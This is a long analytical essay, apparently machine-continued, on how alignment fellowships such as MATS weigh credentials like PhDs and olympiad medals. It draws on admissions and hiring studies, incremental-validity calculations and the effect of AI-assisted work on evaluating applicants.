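The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the application and the decision. Still, mentored research programmes are the only item here that doesn't favour the better-off, probably because several of the programmes David and colleagues counted recruit students from minority or disadvantaged backgrounds. The -0.1 is too small to distinguish from zero.

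These programmes also seem to impress admissions committees. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, estimated that among applicants with similar grades and test scores, those who had taken part in one had an 8-point higher chance of admission. Those with a degree from one of the world's top 25 universities had a 12-point higher chance.

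Research experience in general may be less equally distributed. *Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD program acceptance* covers 15,156 applicants to American programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD. Applicants' number of research experiences was related to their parents' education and family income. The contrast makes sense if organised programmes seek out poorer students while informal laboratory work goes to students who know whom to ask and can afford to work for little or no pay.

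The same problem could arise in alignment if reviewers ask for an independent project instead of a degree, because a project takes months of free time and perhaps some paid computing. This is probably fairer than asking for a PhD, but it is much easier for an applicant with savings than for one with a full-time job and children, who could more easily find time for a short test.

### Women in olympiads and at MATS

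Girls are a small minority at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its *Timeline* lists 69 girls among 630 contestants in 2025 (11%) and 81 among 609 in 2024 (13%), up from 33 among 473 in 2001 (7%). The share has been even lower at the informatics olympiad, where girls never made up more than about 2% of contestants between 1998 and 2006.

Much of the narrowing happens before countries choose their teams. In 2016, girls were about 44% of entrants to an open American contest for pupils in eighth grade and below, according to Science News Explores' *Math isn't just for boys*. High scorers in the contests for older students are invited to a further round that leads to the national olympiad, and girls were only 14% of that group. The two figures cover different students, so they don't show whether girls lost interest, got less encouragement or scored lower. Whatever the cause, a reviewer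 who filters by medals will be choosing from a mostly male group.

Women are a much larger share of the people who apply to MATS. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of men and women who applied in four cohorts and the number who met the mentors' standard for admission:

| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
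| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Men and women passed at similar rates in all four cohorts, with women slightly ahead in two and slightly behind in two. Overall, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, with a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference. The move to central, partly blinded review in cohort 10 had no obvious effect.

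If the share of women among medallists who applied to MATS were the same as among IMO contestants, screening for medals before reading applications would have cut the share of women in cohort 10 from 31% to about 11%. MATS doesn't use this filter, and its results suggest that a programme can be very selective without reducing the share of women.

About two fifths of MATS applicants have no recorded gender, and in cohorts 7 and 8 MATS had to use a stand-in for the mentors' standard. Equal pass rates also don't prove that a process is fair, because the women who apply may be stronger or weaker on average than the men. The analysis covers only gender and race, and most racial groups are too small to draw conclusions from. Because it leaves out university and country, it couldn't detect a selection process that treats men and women alike but favours people from Stanford.

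### A narrower range of ideas and methods

Even a programme that found enough able people could suffer if they all had the same training. Security engineers know how intruders get into systems, which helps researchers prevent a model from escaping a test environment or being stolen. Much of alignment also depends on human behaviour, such as whether a tired reviewer notices that a model's answer is misleading, and social scientists know how to run experiments on this. Philosophers may be able to say what it would mean for a model to be honest or to have a goal, which could help researchers avoid building tests that measure the wrong thing.

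Different credentials would exclude different people from this list. A PhD requirement would admit many philosophers and social scientists but exclude many security engineers, who often learn on the job. An olympiad requirement would exclude nearly all the people in all three groups. MATS reduces this problem by running separate tracks for subjects such as policy and technical governance.

This is an argument rather than a finding, because no study seems to have compared the research of alignment teams with broad backgrounds to that of teams with narrow ones. The closest evidence comes from universities and is mixed.

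*Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024) linked American academics from 1900 to 1969 to census records of their childhood homes. It also used publication records for about 15,500 of them, in mathematics and five sciences. Academics from poorer families published about as much on average as those from richer ones, but were more likely both to publish nothing and to be in the top 1% for number of publications.

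Their papers also seem to have been more original. Abramitzky and colleagues counted papers that introduced a word new to the scientific literature, as a sign of a new concept. Scientists whose fathers were at the 25th income percentile wrote 17% more such papers than those whose fathers were at the 75th. However, the scientists from poorer families got fewer citations, and those from richer families were 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize. The gap in nominations remained after the researchers adjusted for publications and citations.

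So a field that hires only from comfortable backgrounds may lose some unusual ideas, and citation counts may not reveal the loss. But a new word doesn't necessarily signal a good idea, and 17% amounts to only 0.05 extra papers per scientist. Selection could also explain the result. Few children of poor families became professors in those years, and the ones who did may have been unusually independent. Widening access would not necessarily bring in more people like them.

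Xiang and colleagues looked more directly at people who change fields. Of 171,347 PhD applications, 38.5% were to a programme in a different subject from the applicant's last degree. Applicants who made an average-sized change were 5.3% less likely to get in than similar applicants who stayed in their field, a difference of 0.8 percentage points when the overall acceptance rate was 15%. Once enrolled, they took longer to graduate. They published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top performers.

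This is evidence against the hope that newcomers from other fields will usually do better research than specialists. It may even overstate how well newcomers do, because the university may have demanded more of applicants who changed fields. Those it admitted should then have been stronger in other ways, yet they did no better. But many of the changes were small. The most common large one was from physics to astronomy, a much smaller change than a philosopher joining a machine-learning team.

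Counting each person's papers could also miss the main benefit of variety. If a security engineer spends a week showing six colleagues that their test environment leaks, the improvement appears in the colleagues' papers.

### People who never apply

A programme can't tell from its own records how many people it has put off. Suppose that in the invented pool, another 50 strong people saw that the programme favoured medals and decided not to apply. The filter would then find 12 of 150 strong people, a recall of 8%, but the programme would still calculate 12% from the 100 who applied.

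Some able people probably don't apply. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen are running a randomised trial of a programme that helps high-performing African students apply to graduate schools in economics abroad by giving each student a mentor and paying application costs. The obstacle might be fees, students not knowing which programmes suit them, or admissions committees not recognising their universities. The trial is a good way to find out, but its design shows only that these obstacles are plausible.

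Something similar could happen in alignment without any formal rule, as with the Google DeepMind post that a job board listed as requiring a PhD. Even a programme with no requirements may put people off if all the fellows on its website went to famous universities.

Women's share of MATS applicants rose in every cohort from 7 to 10, which is encouraging, but MATS says it can't tell whether its own efforts or changes in the wider pool caused the rise. No alignment programme seems to have tested directly whether such efforts change who applies, for example by showing two versions of an advertisement to similar groups and comparing who applied.

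### When a credential helps an outsider

Some credentials are less tied to privilege than others and can correct for them. A reviewer in California may know nothing about a provincial university in Vietnam, but can compare IMO scores across countries. For an applicant from that university, a contest result may be the only evidence the reviewer can readily interpret. Agarwal and Gaule therefore want olympiads to be used more to find talent in poorer countries. They have a stake in the idea, since they co-founded a fund that supports medallists, but their data support it. An applicant with a high score and few papers may have lacked opportunity rather than ability.

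The argument works for people who reached a contest, but not for a talented student in a country with no serious training programme.

A more worrying objection to dropping credentials is that reviewers, who will still need some way to choose, may turn to people they know. In MATS's summer 2026 round, applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were about twice as likely to be ranked by mentors as other applicants with a referee. Someone from an unknown university in Lagos could find it easier to do well in an online contest than to meet such a referee.

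This kind of contact may help applicants who change fields for a PhD. Xiang and colleagues estimated that having a referee who publishes in the new field reduced the penalty for changing fields by 74%. The estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant on two of their measures of distance between fields but not on the main one. Such a referee may have evidence that the applicant can do the work. But if Stansbury and Rodriguez are right, people from less educated families find these relationships harder to form, so a programme that replaces degrees with personal recommendations could become less open.

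David and colleagues' data complicate this argument, because test scores accounted for much more of better-off applicants' advantage than the prestige of their referees did. This may be partly because committees gave the scores more weight. But standardised evidence isn't neutral either, since preparation takes time and money.

The case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, which Agarwal and Gaule retell, supports a third option, reading the work itself. Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with no formal college education and no contacts when he sent pages of his formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Hardy read them and saw how good they were. Nobody knows how many similar letters went to mathematicians who didn't read them.

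### What happens when employers drop degree requirements

The best evidence on removing a credential requirement comes from ordinary American jobs, and it suggests that changing the advertisement does little by itself to change who gets hired. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, used online career histories to compare whom large companies hired for about 11,300 roles before and after they stopped asking for a degree.

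In roles where companies dropped the degree requirement, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Companies had dropped it for only 3.6% of roles, so Sigelman and colleagues estimated that the change helped about 97,000 people a year out of 77 million hires, or fewer than one hire in 700.

The average hides large differences between companies:

| Group | Share of companies | What happened |
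|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | Hired nearly 20% more people without degrees, and kept doing so |
| In name only | 45% | Little or no change in hiring |
| Backsliders | 18% | Hired more at first, then returned to their old pattern |

Technology companies were overrepresented in the group that changed in name only. Companies in this group already hired somewhat more people without degrees, so they may have had less room to change. But Sigelman and colleagues also point out that hiring managers compare candidates with each other, and can still treat a degree as a sign of quality even when the job doesn't require one. The Hechinger Report's *No college degree, no problem?* quotes an adviser to state governments who sees no reason why managers shouldn't prefer graduates who also have the right skills.

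At the companies that did change, workers without degrees were 10 percentage points more likely than colleagues with degrees to still be there after two years. This suggests that the new hires were at least acceptable, but it doesn't show that they performed better, since people with fewer other options also tend to stay. The study also has no comparison group of similar roles that kept the degree requirement, so some of the 3.5-point rise may have come from a shortage of workers.

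*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a later study of how employers use credentials other than degrees, found a similar result. Among more than 1,000 large employers, those that removed degree requirements increased the share of their hires with such credentials by only 2 points, according to BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*. This isn't quite the same as hiring more people without degrees, because someone can have both a certificate and a degree. The same article cites a 2026 survey in which 23% of employers said they had removed degree requirements from some roles in the previous three years.

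State governments have made similar promises. Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* that in states that committed to dropping degree requirements, the share of government job advertisements asking for a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points with each year of the policy. This shows that the states changed their advertisements as promised, but not that they hired different people. Colorado also set a goal of raising the share of job applicants without a bachelor's degree by 5% by summer 2026, according to ABC 17 News. Such a goal at least draws attention to people who would otherwise never apply.

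This evidence concerns bachelor's degrees in jobs such as web design and logistics, so the numbers won't carry over to PhDs in alignment research. The distinction between what job advertisements require and whom employers hire probably still applies. The main AI labs and MATS have few formal requirements left to remove, so any remaining preference for credentials must enter when somebody reads the application.

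The applicant pool also limits how many people who haven't been to college get in. In MATS's cohorts 6 to 9, they made up only 2% of applicants. Even if reviewers ignored degrees and these applicants passed at the same rate as everyone else, a cohort of 120 would include two or three of them.

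## How much weight should a reviewer give a credential?

A reviewer should usually give a credential less weight than its correlation with research performance suggests, because the rest of the application already provides some of the same information. A reviewer who has read an applicant's thesis learns less from the PhD than one who has seen only the CV. The weight should depend on the credential's incremental validity, which is how much it improves a forecast already based on the other evidence.

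### Adding a credential to a work test

Suppose a programme has both a work test and a credential to go on. Let r1 be the correlation between the test and later performance, r2 the correlation between the credential and later performance, and r12 the correlation between the test and the credential. If the programme gives each its best possible weight, the share of the variation in performance that they explain together is

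R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Take invented values of 0.4 for the test and 0.2 for the credential. The test alone then explains 0.4², or 0.160. What the credential adds depends on how closely it tracks the test:

| Correlation between test and credential | R² from both | Gain over the test alone | Best weight on the credential, relative to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 50% |
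| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.015 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.002 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.013 | -31% |

If the credential and the test score have a correlation of 0.4, the credential adds almost nothing to the prediction, although it would explain 0.040 of the variance by itself. At 0.5 it adds nothing. Above 0.5 its best weight is negative, because applicants who hold the credential do slightly worse than others with the same test score. This could happen if coaching or good equipment had raised their scores.

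No alignment programme seems to have published how well a PhD or a medal predicts research ability, how well the other evidence predicts it, and how strongly the two correlate. The nearest example is MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, which covers 393 empirical applicants who took a test of research taste in summer 2026. The test predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant (AUC 0.634), as did the composite score (AUC 0.624). The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03. If both are normally distributed, combining them should raise the AUC to about 0.68, a much larger gain than two closely correlated scores would give.

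The correlation might be higher among all applicants, since these 393 had already passed a cut based on the composite. The outcome is also mentors' approval rather than research, and the mentors seem to have known the test results when they ranked people.

### Better forecasts and better choices

A better forecast helps a programme only if it changes who gets in. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, give a formula for this. If forecasts and performance follow bell curves, adding a predictor raises the average performance of the people selected by

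(ρ1 − ρ0) × k

standard deviations. Here ρ0 and ρ1 are the correlations between forecast and performance before and after the addition, and k depends on how selective the programme is. It is 1.4 for a programme that takes the top 20% and 2.1 for one that takes the top 5%.

For a programme as selective as MATS, which made offers to 5.7% of applicants, k is about 2.0. With the invented values above, fellows selected on the work test alone would perform 0.80 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Adding the credential would raise this by just under 0.1 if it were unrelated to the test, and by 0.005 if the two correlated at 0.4. The credential would be much more useful to a programme with no work test, where selecting on it alone would give a gain of 0.40.

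Gaebler and colleagues studied 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They forecast students' grades in first-semester economics and statistics, with and without GRE scores, and simulated admitting the top 20%. A GRE score isn't quite a credential, but reviewers use it in much the same way, as a number they can read in a second.

| Other evidence used | R² without GRE | R² with GRE | Average grade of those selected, without GRE | With GRE |
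|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past grades and strength of university | 0.183 | 0.349 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| The same, plus details from transcripts, letters, CVs and essays | 0.239 | 0.350 | 3.62 | 3.64 |

In the first row, adding the GRE to the forecast nearly doubled R² but raised the average grade by only 0.051 points. It changed the decision for 13% of applicants, most of whom were close to the cutoff. When the forecast also used the full application, the gain in average grade fell to 0.028 points, about 0.09 standard deviations.

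The study also has a result about a real credential, the university that awarded the grades. Past grades alone had an R² of 0.08, and adding information about the university raised this to 0.18, probably because an A is harder to get at some universities than at others. When the forecast already included the GRE, the same information raised R² only from 0.31 to 0.35. So the university's name adds much less when a reviewer can use a common test to interpret the grades.

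These results are for coursework grades in statistics, which alignment fellowships don't select for. Only 2,159 of the applicants enrolled, so Gaebler and colleagues had to estimate the grades of the others. They also used language models to extract 396 measures from each application, and a tired reviewer may get much less out of a transcript and three letters. If so, a simple score would be more useful than they found.

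How people combine the evidence may matter more than one extra score. Gaebler and colleagues also rated applicants on a scale from 4 to 20 that included leadership and public service. The applicants the programme admitted averaged 14.9. A statistical model would have selected people averaging 15.5 without the GRE and 15.7 with it. The comparison is biased towards the model, which was built to maximise this rating, while the admissions staff may have had other aims. Still, it is a reason for a programme to fix its weights in advance rather than let each reviewer improvise.

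### Which applications led to research?

Admissions studies that follow students into research find that test scores predict research performance less well than they predict grades. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, tracked 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They compared students by their number of first-author papers, because the first author in this field has usually done most of the work.

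Students with three or more such papers had not entered with noticeably better test scores or grades than students with none, or with more months of research experience. The faculty's interviews, typically five half-hour conversations per applicant, didn't distinguish the groups either.

The exception was a rating, from "exceptional" down to "below average", that each of a student's three referees had to give alongside the letter. Students whose ratings were nearly all "exceptional" went on to write an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 for those whose ratings averaged "outstanding", one step lower. The groups overlapped a lot, and not every comparison was statistically significant. For example, the most productive students had clearly better ratings than those who were only ever co-authors, but not than those who published nothing.

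The finding is useful because alignment employers complain that academic letters are all glowing. Even referees who write only positive letters may give different answers when they must choose between degrees of praise on a form.

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) studied a similar programme at Vanderbilt University and adjusted for the rest of the application, so it came closer to measuring incremental validity. GRE scores predicted first-semester grades moderately well, but they did not help to predict who would publish more first-author papers, win a grant or finish the PhD.

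In programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD, grades, admission test scores and time spent working before medical school, used separately or together, didn't predict how long students took, whether they dropped out, what they published or whether they ended up in research. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, using records of 4,659 graduates from across the United States and 593 students from two universities. At the two universities, adding the admissions committee's overall score for each applicant didn't help to predict who would drop out or end up in research.

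All three studies cover only people who were admitted, so their results are subject to range restriction and selection bias. They don't show that an admissions office could choose applicants at random. North Carolina received about 1,300 applications a year and enrolled about 85 people, nearly all of whom had already done substantial research. Some outcomes in the MD-PhD study also depend on preference. For example, a graduate who goes into private practice may be an excellent scientist who likes treating patients.

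The same selection problems apply to the referees' ratings, yet the ratings still predicted publications. This makes the contrast between ratings and test scores in Hall and colleagues' results more convincing than any single null result. But if the committee relied more heavily on test scores than on ratings, selection could still have hidden more of the scores' value.

### Work samples and structured interviews

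Research on hiring covers far more people, though in ordinary jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set out how well common selection methods predict job performance, according to their own 2022 estimates and Schmidt and Hunter's from 1998. The last column is the range that should contain the true correlation in 80% of settings:

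| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 to 0.21 |

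In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a common standard. These scores correlate with job performance about twice as strongly as impressions from an ordinary conversation. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as debugging a training run.

The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. About 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, and Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction is usually small in such samples. Oh, Le and Roth replied that it can be large there too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think this happens only when the employer hired very selectively, using something very similar to the test being studied. If Oh, Le and Roth are right about typical cases, the true figures lie between the two columns.

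These studies also illustrate incremental validity. Under the old estimates, removing the mental ability test from a set of six methods lowered the combined score's correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new estimates, removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.56, because the other five methods provided most of the predictive power. A PhD or a medal could likewise add little to an application that also includes a work test and a structured interview.

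Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples don't suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. A physicist who has never trained a language model will do badly on a test of training one, even if three weeks of practice would close the gap. Tests of general ability remain the best available predictor of how well people learn in long and expensive training. For a fellowship that intends to teach people, an olympiad score or a hard mathematics degree might therefore provide information that a work sample misses.

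### Four ways to use a credential

A programme can require a credential, give points for it, use it to break ties, or take a second look at applicants who have it. We can compare the drawbacks of these options using the previous section's pool of 2,000 applicants, in which 12 of the 60 medallists and 88 of the other 1,940 are strong. Suppose a quick automatic screen lets through 600 applicants, 60 of them strong, and works equally well for medallists and others. Reviewers then spend 15 minutes on each remaining application.

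| Use of the medal | Applications read | Hours of reading | Strong applicants nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requirement, instead of the screen | 60 | 15 | 88 |
| Points in the screen, enough to get every medallist through | 600 | 150 | about 37 |
| Tie-breaker after reading | 600 | 150 | 40 |
| Second look for medallists who fail the screen | 639 | 160 | about 35 |

(The row for points assumes that the medallists push out 39 applicants near the line, two of them strong.)

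A hard requirement saves a lot of time but loses nearly all the strong applicants. It is defensible when nobody could take up the place without the credential, for example because the only available visa requires a degree. Stating the requirement early then saves applicants time too. It is much harder to defend as a guess about ability, because it excludes anyone without the credential, however good their other evidence is.

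Giving points for a credential requires no extra reading, but it is easy to award too many. Suppose a fifth of applicants hold the credential in the first table, and it correlates at 0.4 with the work test. A programme that looked at each predictor separately would treat the credential as worth 1.25 standard deviations on the test, but the best bonus is about 0.31, a quarter as much. Points are defensible if the programme has estimated how much the credential and the work test overlap, ideally from its own records, and if nothing else in the score already rewards the credential. A rubric for "research experience" probably does reward a PhD, so separate points for the degree would count it twice.

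Using a credential to break ties takes no time and affects few people, but it also achieves little. Gaebler and colleagues' results suggest that swapping applicants near the cutoff barely changes the quality of the group, so a programme could break ties at random or in favour of a background that the cohort lacks. This would also keep the same applicants from losing every tie at every programme.

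The second look is the easiest option to defend when the first screen is crude. In the invented pool, it means reading 39 more applications, about five of them from strong applicants, or one in eight, compared with one in 39 among everyone else who failed the screen. MATS did something similar in summer 2026 for applicants with high coding scores. A medal should entitle an applicant to a second reading but not to a place, and the programme has to add ten hours of reviewing time rather than take them from other applicants.

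Applicants without a medal also need some protection from a bad screen. Rereading a random 200 of the other rejected applications would take 50 hours and turn up about five strong people. This is an inefficient way to find them, but it would give the programme a rough estimate of how many it is missing, which it can't get from its ordinary records.

### Hiding credentials and allowing for opportunity

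Academic conferences have long hidden credentials until reviewers have judged the work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used double-blind review in 2026, hiding authors' names from reviewers, according to its *Call for Papers*. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, still hides names during review and publishes them afterwards, even for papers it rejects.

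Blind review of fellowship applications requires a person or software to remove the names, which won't always hide who the applicant is. A research plan that mentions a company's internal model reveals the employer, and in a small field a mentor may recognise the project. No alignment programme seems to have published a trial comparing blind with open review, so it isn't clear how much difference blinding would make. Scoring the work blind before looking at the CV still takes little effort, and it leaves a record of how far the CV changed the reviewer's mind.

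The second step is needed because a blind reviewer can't tell what an applicant had to work with. The formula for R² shows why this information can be valuable even if it predicts nothing by itself. Suppose that past output correlates at 0.4 with performance in a fellowship and at 0.5 with the applicant's past opportunities. Suppose also that opportunity has no correlation with performance, because the fellowship gives everyone the same support. Then

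R² = 0.4² / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.213

which is higher than the 0.160 from past output alone, and even higher than the 0.200 from adding an unrelated credential. The reviewer gets this gain by giving opportunity a negative weight, half as large as the positive weight on output. In plain words, the reviewer marks down achievements that came with a lot of help.

This works only if the fellowship evens out the support. In a job where people must find their own collaborators and computing power, someone who already has them may well do better. Reviewers are also likely to guess at opportunity from a person's country or university, which would favor a rich student at an obscure university. It is safer to ask how many months the work took, whether the applicant was also employed, how much computing power they used, who chose the question and who helped. Applicants can exaggerate hardship, but a referee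 can check most of these answers.

### What AI has changed by late 2026

AI systems now get full marks at the IMO. A medal is still as good evidence of the medallist's own ability as it was before, since contestants work under supervision and without a computer, but that ability may now be less scarce. Agarwal and Gaule's contestants competed between 1981 and 2000 and mostly had to find their own proofs in their research, so nobody knows whether scores will predict research as well when AI can find many of the proofs. More of the work left to people may be choosing the right assumptions, which the contest doesn't test.

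AI agents now write much of the code. Hiring managers MATS interviewed expected research taste to matter more, and said that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. If they are right, years spent maintaining a large system may become better evidence, even as a programming medal loses value.

AI more directly affects evidence that people produce unsupervised. ICLR reports that users can now have AI systems write something that looks like a paper, even if they cannot check its main claims. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, says that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theory conferences, is becoming more common. So a paper may show little or nothing about its author, even if it is good.

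In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic argues that good papers become harder to find as the number of ordinary ones grows. That would make it harder for a reviewer to count only the good ones.

Take-home tests have the same weakness. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took its research-taste test for misusing AI. The flagged applicants averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of those it placed in the top tier, so without the flags they would have looked like some of the best applicants. We can't tell from these figures how many others misused AI without being noticed.

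This could raise the value of credentials earned under supervision, even though the credentials themselves haven't improved. Return to the work test with a correlation of 0.4 and the credential with a correlation of 0.2. Suppose that hidden use of AI adds so much noise to the test that its correlation with performance halves to 0.2, and its correlation with the credential halves from 0.4 to 0.2:

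| | R² from the test | R² from both | Gain from the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.002 |
| After | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.027 |

The credential now improves the programme's forecasts more than ten times as much as before. But the forecasts are much less accurate overall, and relying on the credential recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. Supervising the test or questioning applicants about their answers could recover most of it. Programmes with the resources to do either should prefer that to giving credentials more weight.

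Some credentials will lose value as AI use spreads. This is less of a concern for olympiad medals, because contestants sit a supervised exam. A PhD depends partly on papers and a thesis that AI may have helped to write, so a doctorate from 2029 may be weaker evidence than one from 2021, unless the examiners question the student closely. Fortnow (2026) says in *How Will We Judge?* that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes the information in them less clear. A rating form or a phone call would be harder to outsource to AI.

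### The response in theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists had to deal with this early, because AI has become very good at proving theorems. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

For 2027, STOC has dropped anonymity and requires authors to put their names on submissions. They must also post their papers publicly, disclose any substantial use of AI, and submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work and what is new about it. Nobody may appear on more than five submissions. Despite this limit, the public list has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC calls these policies experiments.

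When authors are named, a famous university can again sway reviewers. STOC accepted this risk partly so that people would have to stand behind their work. A fellowship doesn't face quite the same choice, because it can score a written sample without names and then interview the applicant about it.

ICLR uses authors' track records to ration reviewers' attention. For 2027, each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Qualifying generally requires having published at a major conference in the field. In 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by authors on its reviewing committee. But ICLR says many of the papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent.

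ICLR's rule is a better use of a credential than a ban, because every newcomer can still get one paper read. ICLR admits that the rule will hurt some people, including established researchers from other disciplines. It also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified co-author who did none of the work. If that became common, co-authorship with a well-known person would be weaker evidence.

A group of theory faculty has proposed hiring guidelines that Fortnow quotes and broadly endorses. Departments would consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026 and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, perhaps through a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or longer technical interviews.

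The date favours people who had published a lot before mid-2026, when papers were harder to produce. A student who started research that autumn can show only three papers, however many they have written. Still, three are enough to judge a newcomer, and the limit removes the incentive to generate more. Fortnow also asks whether departments might reward access to more expensive AI models, which is another reason to ask applicants what resources they had.

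An alignment programme could copy the test of understanding fairly easily. It might ask applicants why they ran one experiment rather than another, which result surprised them, and what they would do if a key assumption were false. Asking everyone the same questions would also make the test a structured interview. At 20 minutes each, interviewing the 189 applicants whom MATS's streams ranked in summer 2026 would take 63 hours, or less than 40 minutes for each of MATS's roughly 100 mentors.
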